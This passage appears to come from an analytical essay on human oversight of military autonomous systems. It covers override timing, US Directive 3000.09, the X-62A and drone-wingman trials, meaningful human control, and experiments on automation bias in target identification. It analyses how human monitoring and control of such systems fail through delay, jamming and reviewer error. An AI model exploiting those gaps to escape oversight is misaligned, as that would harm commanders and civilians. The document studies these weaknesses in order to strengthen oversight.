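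Intervention helps only if people can tell bad runs from good ones, and the participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment could not. They adjusted 64 per cent of the recommendations with smaller errors but only 60 per cent of those with the largest errors, and they made smaller changes to the latter. Being able to adjust the recommendations made people slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles against 17.4 for those who could not. Well-calibrated confidence would have been lower too, but their confidence in their final predictions was higher, at 48 out of 100 against 41.

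Dietvorst and colleagues found that people with some control made smaller errors. This is compatible with Sele and Chugunova's result because the two studies compared control with different alternatives. Most of Dietvorst's participants who could not change the model rejected it and used their own, less accurate forecasts, so control helped by persuading people to use the model. Sele and Chugunova's participants had to accept the advice if they had no control, and advice from either source was equally good, so only adjustments could change accuracy. Bohlen and colleagues' findings resemble both results. People who could adjust the model freely had an average error of 100 bicycles, compared with 128 for people who could not adjust it, but the model's own average error was only about 80.

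In the launcher search, the value of an override therefore depends on what the unit would do without one. If the operator would otherwise search all the video by eye, an override may help by making the operator more willing to use the software, even if the operator intervenes badly. If the unit would fly the software-controlled mission anyway, the override helps only if the operator's interventions are good. A trained operator may do better than a student, particularly with information that the software lacks. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people and the algorithm had the same facts, so nobody could add information like a radio message about an ambulance.

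### The time condition

An abort, correction or takeover can prevent a loss only if it takes effect before the loss becomes irreversible. The condition is:

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time for the machine to act < time remaining

Suppose an aircraft begins a descent and people on the ground will hear it in 12 seconds. The operator takes four seconds to notice and three to decide, the command takes one second to arrive, and the aircraft needs two seconds to level off. That takes 10 seconds in total, leaving two to spare. If the link adds three seconds, the aircraft levels off one second too late. Video delay also counts, because the operator cannot notice the descent until the picture arrives.

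These times vary between missions, so the condition is met only with some probability. If the operator would recognise 80 per cent of failures and could act in time on three quarters of those, the catch rate is 60 per cent, as in the example above. If a slow link reduces the share of recognised failures that the operator can act on in time to three eighths, the catch rate falls to 30 per cent, even though the operator's judgement is as good as before.

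When the operator has a veto, a slow answer means a lost opportunity rather than an exposed aircraft. However, the launcher may drive away in the meantime, and the operator may approve a descent based on an old picture. Designers can also give the operator more time by slowing the machine's actions, or by moving the decision earlier, to when the operator draws the search area and sets its limits.

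In some missions, none of these solutions gives people enough time. In *‘It’s not science fiction’*, Barrett (2026) reported that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, discussing defence against massed drones, said trust in the system is crucial when a threat leaves only seconds to respond. He described people starting "in the loop" and eventually ending up outside it. Epirus has a commercial interest in counter-drone weapons, but the problem is real. When an attack leaves too little time for an abort, an override gives people no good reason to trust the weapon, so before they switch it on they need evidence of how it performs alone.

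### Whether reliance under control is trust

Trust involves accepting vulnerability, so it may seem unnecessary for a person who can undo everything the machine does. On this view, an override makes people more willing to use a machine because they no longer need to trust it.

The objection holds when control is perfect, but few missions allow that. In the worked example, the operator with a good link is still vulnerable to an expected loss of 6.7, down from 10. The link, the button or the operator's own attention could also fail. Sending the aircraft under those conditions does involve trust, but in the machine, equipment and person together. A measure of reliance on that combination could overstate the operator's trust in the software.

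Control may lead to trust indirectly, by getting people to use a machine long enough to form a view of it. Dietvorst and colleagues offer some evidence for this. In their first two experiments, people chose a model far more often when they could adjust it, but the researchers found no interesting differences between the groups in how confident people were in the model. In a third experiment, 818 people online did a practice round before choosing a method for the next round. Those who had been free to adjust the model were more likely to believe that it forecast better than they did, and to use it again.

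To test whether operators rely on the override or have learned about the aircraft, researchers could let them use an override for several weeks, remove it, and see whether they still sent the aircraft. If use fell to its level before the override was introduced, the operators had been relying on the override. If use stayed high in conditions where the aircraft performed well and fell where they performed badly, the operators had learned something about the aircraft. Dietvorst's third experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because participants could choose an adjustable model again in the second round.

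### What military experts said they wanted

There is little direct evidence from people with military experience. McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, surveyed 12 people with experience of military command and control to get advice on designing a simulator for research on teams of people and AI. All 12 worked for Sonalysts, the company that ran the survey, and had little or no experience of autonomous agents.

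One respondent said that an agent would lose their trust if it acted without human permission, and one preferred people to be in the loop rather than on it. Another doubted that the law would ever let an autonomous teammate replace a person in a decision to fire. When the researchers asked what would build trust, two respondents mentioned an agent's ability to signal that a problem is "out of bounds", or beyond what it can handle. One mentioned its ability to bring a person back in smoothly to deal with such problems.

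The sample is too small to establish military opinion, so the answers are only suggestions to test. They do fit the time condition, though. If an aircraft reports that smoke has made its camera unreliable, the operator doesn't lose time discovering the problem. A report 30 seconds before the aircraft reaches the village leaves time to look at the map and choose another route. If the aircraft hands over control with only two seconds left, the operator is formally responsible for it but can do almost nothing to control it.

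The 12 respondents also rated possible features of the simulated agents in the research tool. On a five-point scale of agreement, they gave an average of 4.50 to accepting guidance from teammates as priorities change, and 4.25 to warning teammates not to rely on the automation where it is likely to fail. These ratings reflect what the respondents considered important. McCarthy and colleagues did not test whether either feature would change what people delegated.

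### The X-62A and its safety pilots

The US Air Force has tested AI in a real aircraft with a human able to override it. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat fighter. DARPA (2023) reported that a safety pilot was aboard during early flights to take control if anything went wrong. The tests produced no major problems but showed some differences from simulation, which is a good reason to have a safety pilot aboard.

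The programme later staged dogfights against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. This is an impressive result for the software, but it is weaker evidence about how often the override would be needed, because the programme had only 21 test flights. Even if every flight had included a dogfight, software that needed disengaging on one flight in ten would have about an 11 per cent chance of completing all 21 without being disengaged. Engineers also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights did not all test the same system.

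The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have closed that gap in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot would hardly have had time to notice a problem, decide what to do and turn away. To be useful, the override had to come at an earlier warning sign, such as the AI crossing an agreed limit. The team allowed for some of this risk by flying defensive manoeuvres before nose-to-nose attacks.

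Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) quoted Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, as saying that the X-62A flights were "really about building trust in responsible AI". DARPA had announced in 2023 that the Test Pilot School was helping to measure how well pilots trusted the AI in a dogfight, but Kohler's account of the results includes no such measurements. A safety pilot who did not disengage the AI during a flight could have trusted it, or could have been nervous throughout but seen no reason to act.

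In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A during a simulated dogfight. FlightGlobal reported that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the flight controls. Kendall accepted a physical risk, which no participant in the forecasting experiments did. But he was relying on the safety pilot in the back seat as well as the AI.

### Drone wingmen

The Air Force is now applying this work to Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters. They have no safety pilot aboard, so anyone intervening has to do so by radio, often while flying another aircraft. The service has known about this problem for some time. Losey (2022) noted in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* that the service still had to work out how pilots would control the drones.

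The aircraft have since developed quickly. Anduril emphasised that its YFQ-44A flew semi-autonomously on its first test flight (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*). By September 2026 the rival FQ-42A from General Atomics was flying with crewed fighters, but trials of actual teamwork were still to come (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). In October an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit for the first time, giving it "high-level directives" (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Then, in a test reported on 2 December, a YFQ-42 launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

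These flights show that a fighter pilot can direct a drone and that a drone can release a missile, but not whether a pilot in combat could notice a bad decision and cancel it in time. High-level directives reduce the pilot's work but make bad decisions harder to notice, because a pilot who has ordered a drone to search an area has less reason to watch it than one who is steering it.

The number of drones can also affect how quickly a pilot intervenes. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reported that officials and companies have suggested pairing each crewed fighter with three to eight drones. Suppose that a pilot looks at each drone in turn for three seconds. If a drone makes a mistake just after the pilot looks away, the pilot will not look at it again for six seconds with three drones, or 21 seconds with eight. This assumes that the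 pilot does nothing else, which is impossible in a fighter. At a conference in December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned of a "massive cognitive load" that was already overwhelming operators in real time.

Cropsey wanted pilots to have simple, intuitive decisions and the Air Force to make its mistakes in simulation before risking lives. Researchers could also use simulation to test the time condition directly, by inserting faults into some of the drones, recording how long pilots took to notice and cancel each one, and comparing the results with how many faults the pilots had expected to catch.

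## Human oversight: who authorises, watches and answers for the system

Human oversight is the standing arrangement under which people authorise, watch and review an autonomous system, and may intervene in what it does. Different people often carry out these four parts. Oversight determines who sends an aircraft, who has the authority to intervene by cancelling its descent, and who must explain the result.

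| Part | In the launcher search | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Testing the aircraft; drawing the search area and marking the village | Engineers, test officials, lawyers, the commander |
| Authorisation | Deciding to send the aircraft today, in this weather | The commander |
| Monitoring | Watching positions, video and alerts | The operator |
| Review afterwards | Comparing the flight log with the orders and investigating errors | Senior officers, investigators |

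Oversight can exist without intervention. If the operator watches a faultless search for an hour without intervening, and the commander reads the log the next morning, all four parts of oversight have worked. Some oversight remains even where nobody can intervene. A commander who sends the aircraft behind a mountain, out of radio range, cannot monitor them but can still set limits, authorise the flight and review it.

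People can also intervene in a mission that nobody oversees. A mechanic who sees an aircraft heading for a power line and hits the emergency stop has intervened, even if nobody is responsible for watching the mission or finding out what went wrong.

Oversight gives people more reasons to trust a system than an override does. The soldiers in the convoy cannot control the aircraft, but they may still rely on its search if they believe that competent people tested the aircraft, chose a suitable mission and will answer for mistakes.

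### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets on its own once someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track targets by itself, but it attacks only those that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group.

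Commanders and operators of either kind must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify what level is appropriate. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement in which US diplomats at the United Nations defended this vagueness, arguing that the right level depends on where a weapon operates.

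The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, though many people assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the earlier version neither required this nor used the phrase. The 2023 revision did not add the requirement, so a commander can exercise judgment before launch, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, and leave the weapon to select its targets.

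The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt, to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated and complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. Interfaces must show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If engineers change a weapon after its initial operational tests, it needs further testing.

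Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before forces use them. The officials must review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt from these reviews, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles by intercepting sudden or massed attacks. They may attack only equipment, and an operator must be able to stop them before they do unacceptable damage.

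These rules are meant to reduce risk to an acceptable level, not to eliminate it. The directive states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the four search aircraft, even though a false report from them could send a convoy into danger. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

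The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch wanted the department to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a US legislative provision that would require waivers to be reported.

Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) considered the revised directive helpful because it turned a vague review process into a clear procedure. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The clearer procedure may help trustworthy weapons reach soldiers sooner, though it does not by itself make a weapon safer.

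On 5 June 2026, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked how the department would protect service members and allies if the new rules shortened testing or restricted the judgment of commanders and operators. The deadline passed on 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revised directive, so the January 2023 version remains the latest public text.

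O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. Such a provision would have the force of law, so the Pentagon could not rewrite it as it can its own directive.

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than Directive 3000.09, so the finding does not show that any weapon skipped its senior review. But it gives soldiers a reason to ask which checks their system has passed.

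### British and international rules

Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence policy published in November 2024, covers "dependable" AI throughout defence. It is not limited to weapons, so it would also apply to AI in unarmed search aircraft. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. This addresses who answers for a system more directly than a rule about controls or displays would.

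International talks have lasted more than a decade without settling what people must control. Parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2013 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. In 2023, the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding agreement by 2026 to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security. States made little progress, partly because they disagreed over how to define those weapons.

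The expert group in these talks has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*. A commander can exercise judgement before launch and then have no contact with the weapon, but control usually includes some power over what happens next. States can still disagree about when that power is necessary, because the new phrase requires only what is "context-appropriate".

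On 21 November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft them and that governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. For now, the decision gives soldiers no new protection that could justify greater trust.

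### Safer systems and more trusted systems

People often defend human oversight by claiming that it makes a system safer and that it makes people trust the system. These claims need different evidence. Comparing accident and error rates with and without a given form of oversight would test whether it makes the system safer, but not whether it makes people trust the system.

Having a responsible person approve each use of force does not guarantee safety. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and the platoon's snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were hit, one by a bullet and the other by a ricochet.

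Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's. The platoon had clear authorisation and accountability, but neither prevented the mistake. Ramos still argues that people should make lethal decisions in close ground combat, because soldiers can infer intentions from context and AI cannot. But Ramos also thinks AI might have helped that day by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. The engagement shows that several reports can agree and still be wrong, though a single case cannot establish whether a machine would have done better.

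An approver adds the most safety when they can catch errors that the machine misses. If software proposes 100 targets and five are wrong, an approver with separate information, such as reports from a nearby patrol, might reject four of the five. An approver who sees only the blurred images that misled the software might reject one. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, so soldiers who know nothing else about them may trust them equally, even though the second lets through four times as many wrong targets. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily, could widen that difference.

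Paul Lushenko (2025) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval war colleges about their trust in AI used for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature affected the officers' answers. Their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features, which suggests that oversight affects trust but does not determine it alone.

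Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) surveyed cadets, who will become officers but have little or no experience of command. Such surveys can show which kinds of oversight make AI more acceptable to military personnel, but not whether their trust is justified, because the systems described are imaginary and have no actual failure rate.

Human supervision might raise officers' trust in the system even if the supervisor received information late and could correct almost nothing. Researchers could test this by telling officers how well each supervisor detects errors, then checking whether trust rises more under supervisors who detect errors well.

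### When the radio link fails

Continuous supervision of a remote weapon needs a working radio link, which an enemy can jam. The signals may also help the enemy locate the operator. Designers therefore have to decide what the weapon will do if it loses contact, and every option has drawbacks.

A weapon that stops or returns home when it loses its link cannot attack anything new without supervision, but an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If the enemy jams 40 of 100 missions, those 40 fail even if the software is perfect. A weapon that continues towards a target a person has already selected is harder for the enemy to stop, but civilians may have arrived since the selection. If the weapon may also select new targets, it can keep fighting without a link, but people then have to rely entirely on its testing and limits.

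Some weapons can already act without a link to an operator, though how much people decide varies. According to Just Security, the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, can operate where radio control is impossible and can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine's drones in Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, could also continue after losing their signal, but operators had selected the final target groups on their screens.

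Directive 3000.09 lists jamming and degraded communications as possible causes of failure. The 2023 version has no separate rule for a lost link, so its general rule on engagements applies. A weapon that can no longer stay within its commander's intended limits must stop or request more operator input, and without a link it can only stop. Losing the link does not by itself require a weapon to stop if it can still stay within those limits.

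How precisely people set the limits therefore matters a great deal. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that it spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive treats a particular formation as a specific group that an operator can select, but it is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm broke the laws of war during that hunt.

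A time limit can reduce this problem. Suppose that in every five minutes there is a 4 per cent chance that the scene changes enough to make an approval wrong:

chance that the approval is out of date = 1 − 0.96^(minutes since approval ÷ 5)

After 20 minutes the chance is about 15 per cent. A commander who will accept at most 10 per cent should make the approval expire after just under 13 minutes, whether or not the link is working. The 4 per cent is hard to estimate, especially when the enemy is trying to move unpredictably.

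Losing the link should also change how much people trust the weapon, depending on what their trust was based on. Operators who were confident only because they could watch the video no longer have that reason, while those who relied on test results can reasonably stay confident if the tests included jamming under similar conditions. Researchers could examine this by cutting the link in a simulation and asking operators to estimate the chance of success immediately before and after. Well-calibrated operators would lower their estimates by about as much as the loss of supervision lowered the actual success rate.

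### Meaningful human control and meaningful human command

Meaningful human control is the best-known attempt to define how much human involvement is enough. In an influential 2015 account, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argued that people must make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to make sure that their action is lawful, so a supervisor who presses "approve" without understanding what the weapon will attack does not meet the standard. Engineers must design and test the weapon for effective control, and its operators must be properly trained.

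Hepworth and colleagues argue that the concept suits machines with little autonomy. They say it assumes micromanagement and so prevents armed forces from making full use of more capable machines. They also note that it has no agreed definition.

Defenders of meaningful human control must decide whether it requires the power to change what the weapon does throughout a mission. If it does, control ends when an enemy jams the communications link. If an informed decision before launch is enough, control can survive jamming, but the term may then cover a weapon that searches alone for hours. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions do not explicitly require continuous contact, so the charge of micromanagement applies better to stricter versions than to theirs. Defenders could answer the charge of vagueness by stating how long and over how large an area a decision made before launch remains valid.

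Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" instead. They draw on Australian military doctrine, in which command includes responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, while control is a narrower authority over how others carry out orders. Under mission command, which many Western armed forces officially follow, a commander explains the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, but lets subordinates decide how to achieve that result. Subordinates can then keep working towards the commander's aim when they lose contact.

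Mission command would move much of the oversight of autonomous systems into orders and limits that people set beforehand. The commander in the launcher search might order the aircraft to find the launcher by noon, stay inside the valley and avoid the village, then let the software plan the rest. The commander would still monitor progress but would no longer need to supervise every turn and descent, and a brief loss of contact would disrupt oversight less.

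The most serious objection is that mission command depends on subordinates who understand what their commander wants. If refugees had camped just outside the marked village, a sergeant would probably realise that the ban on flying over the village was meant to protect them too, but the aircraft might obey the order exactly and fly low over the camp. A sergeant could also refuse an unlawful order or be punished for recklessness. Because an aircraft cannot bear responsibility in that way, the commander would answer for choices they neither made nor saw.

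Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do, and for several principles they answer "Yes and No", depending on the machine's role and its relationship to people. More thorough orders and tests would narrow the gap, but no list of limits will include everything a good sergeant would notice. The concept therefore seems most suitable for narrow missions in predictable surroundings, such as defending a ship from missiles in open sea, and least suitable for a search near civilians.

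Neither concept has good evidence behind it about operational trust. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an imagined military operation, which can show how orders might work but not how real commanders would respond. A commander used to trusting human subordinates might trust machines too readily if the word "command" suggested that machines understood orders as people do. An experiment could test whether the word affects reliance by giving one group of officers a briefing that uses it and another group the same facts without it.

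### People as handlers of opaque systems

Some AI systems are opaque, meaning that their users cannot fully see how they reach a decision. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people at first treat such systems somewhat like working dogs and think of themselves as handlers rather than users. A handler cannot inspect a dog's reasoning but can learn what the dog does well, where it becomes unreliable and when to hold it back. The handler also remains clearly responsible for taking the dog into a particular situation.

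Wood describes the kind of trust this requires using a distinction from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. Performance trust is about whether something is capable and reliable, and moral trust is about whether it is sincere and ethical. An aircraft that finds launchers in all weather deserves performance trust for that task. If it also guides missiles but never checks whether civilians are nearby, its accuracy is not a reason to trust it to show restraint.

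The mission affects which kind matters more. In Wood's example, a regular army fighting a similar enemy may trust a highly lethal drone because it kills reliably. Peacekeepers may find the same drone untrustworthy because it does not suit their task. Safeguards that sometimes prevent a drone from striking may make it less reliable as a weapon but more acceptable to peacekeepers.

The handler proposal relies most directly on performance trust built through training and repeated use. Handlers need to know how a drone behaves, including whether it holds back near civilians, but they don't have to believe it has good intentions. They must use their own moral judgment about where to send it. This could be a realistic basis for trust in systems that even their designers cannot fully explain. It is harder to reconcile with Directive 3000.09, which requires relevant personnel to be able to understand,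 audit and explain the technology, to a degree that depends on how much harm a failure could do.

Wood accepts that the comparison with animals is imperfect and treats it only as a starting point, before people eventually come to regard such systems as collaborators. An important difference is that software can change suddenly. A handler who has worked with the same dog for three years can usually expect it to behave much the same tomorrow, but an overnight update could change all four search aircraft at once, and the operator's experience of the old version might then be misleading. Engineers can test the new software before release, but the operator also needs to fly with it in safe conditions before relying on habits learned from the old one.

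## When trust weakens oversight: over-reliance and rejection

An operator who has watched the four search aircraft perform well for thirty missions has good reason to trust them, and will probably replay less of their video on the next mission. If the software then misses a launcher, this operator is less likely to notice than a newcomer who still checks everything. Even justified trust can weaken oversight, because operators reasonably check a machine less when it rarely fails.

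*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two errors that come from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine more than its accuracy warrants. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as did the operator who saw no alert over the snowy valley and reported it clear. In an error of commission, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice, for example by calling in an attack on a grain lorry that the software has labelled a launcher.

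An operator can follow wrong advice without being biased. If the software identifies 95 per cent of vehicles correctly and the operator alone identifies 80 per cent, an operator with no other information should follow the software, and will be wrong one time in 20. The same operator would show bias by following the software when clear video showed that it had misidentified a grain lorry, or by not checking video that was one click away.

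Algorithm aversion, or rejecting automated advice that is better than the alternative, can also lead to deaths. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) warns that operators who distrust the system and supervise it too closely may not let it respond fast enough when many ballistic missiles arrive at once.

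### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a more reliable machine can have a less capable supervisor. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, but the argument applies wherever people watch a machine and take over when it fails:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually means monitoring the machine and handling its failures.
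2. People are bad at monitoring when almost nothing happens.
3. People who no longer do a job themselves lose their skill at it, and lose track of the current situation.
4. Machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, when taking over needs more skill than routine work does.
5. So as a machine becomes more reliable, its supervisor gets less practice and is less ready for the failures that remain.

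Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Hawley saw a similar pattern in Patriot crews. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Experimental evidence also supports this pattern. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

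More accurate software can still be the better choice for armed forces even if operators catch a smaller share of its misses. Suppose that the old search software misses 10 launchers in every 100 and the operator catches six of those, so four escape. New software misses only one in 100, but the operator now catches just a tenth of the misses, so 0.9 escape on average. The danger is that the commander may still assume that the operator catches 60 per cent of misses, and so expect only 0.4 to escape, less than half the true figure.

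### When a reviewer adds errors

A reviewer can trust software too much and too little at the same time. Suppose that software makes 400 recommendations about whether vehicles are military, and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches six of the 20 errors, but also overturns 19 (5 per cent) of the 380 correct recommendations. With 14 errors missed and 19 introduced, the total is 33 errors, compared with 20 without any review.

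Review reduces the number of errors only if:

20 × detection rate > 380 × false-rejection rate

The detection rate must therefore be more than 19 times the false-rejection rate. A reviewer who overturns 5 per cent of the right recommendations must catch more than 95 per cent of the wrong ones. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the wrong ones can overturn at most five of the right ones, about 1.3 per cent.

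| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations caught (of 20) | Right recommendations overturned (of 380) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| The reviewer above | 6 | 19 | 33 |
| Much better at catching errors | 18 | 19 | 21 |
| Much less likely to overturn right ones | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| Better at both | 12 | 4 | 12 |

Review, like an override, helps less when the machine is more accurate. If 80 of the 400 recommendations were wrong, the original reviewer would catch 24 of them and overturn 16 correct ones, leaving 72 errors instead of 80.

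Counting errors treats them all as equally serious, which they may not be. If the reviewer's six catches each prevent an attack on civilians, and the 19 wrong reversals each let a military vehicle escape, many commanders would accept the trade. On these figures, review is worthwhile if a missed error is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a wrong reversal.

Telling this reviewer to be more sceptical would probably raise both rates, and telling them to trust the software more would probably lower both. Neither instruction would give the reviewer the separate information they need to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

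### West Point cadets and the public

Two linked experiments recorded what people did with advice, whereas Lushenko's surveys of officers and cadets recorded what people thought of imaginary systems. The original experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, using the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then 10 test rounds.

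In most test rounds, participants then received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained. They decided at random whether its recommendation was right.

People's background in AI affected how often they changed their answers after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. They estimated a 20 per cent chance of switching for people with the least AI background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. They interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

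The pattern is plausible, but switching answers is not always a mistake, since users should change a wrong answer after good advice. People with the most AI background might have rejected more bad advice, more good advice or both. Few participants scored near the top of the index, and three quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the estimate for the most experienced people rests on relatively little data.

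In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their analysis of bias included only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
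|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer to match wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the advice was wrong, after adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. The estimates in the third row are more informative than the raw shares, because about half of the rounds had correct advice and so couldn't produce this error. They also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the matched public sample. This suggests the cadets' reliance had better resolution, at least in response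 to what they read about testing.

The last row, which the researchers call algorithm aversion, is hard to interpret. It appears to include everyone who did not switch after right advice, even those whose first answer already agreed with it. If only half of the cadets' 516 rounds had right advice, the 229 cases of "aversion" would mean they rejected it almost nine times in ten. But they had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so most of them probably had no reason to change their answers. The paper's conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias is therefore unreliable. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer.

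The comparison between the groups has other limits. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after generative AI had become far more familiar. Only 45 per cent of the invited cadets completed the survey, which earned them a small amount of course credit. The public's practice scores were also little better than guessing, and someone who cannot identify an aircraft has good reason to accept help. Adjusting for practice scores reduces that problem but may not remove it. The design also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

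The result is still the best available evidence that future officers do not automatically defer to a machine. It is weaker evidence about a captain who has used the same reliable system every day for a year, which is the situation in Bainbridge's argument.

### Changing a decision to kill

Civilian volunteers deferred much more often when the task made them unsure of themselves. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Each participant saw eight pictures of places for about two thirds of a second each, with symbols marking them as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian.

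A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant at random. The participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded all participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said it could be wrong.

| Result | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
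| Reversed decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final accuracy when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

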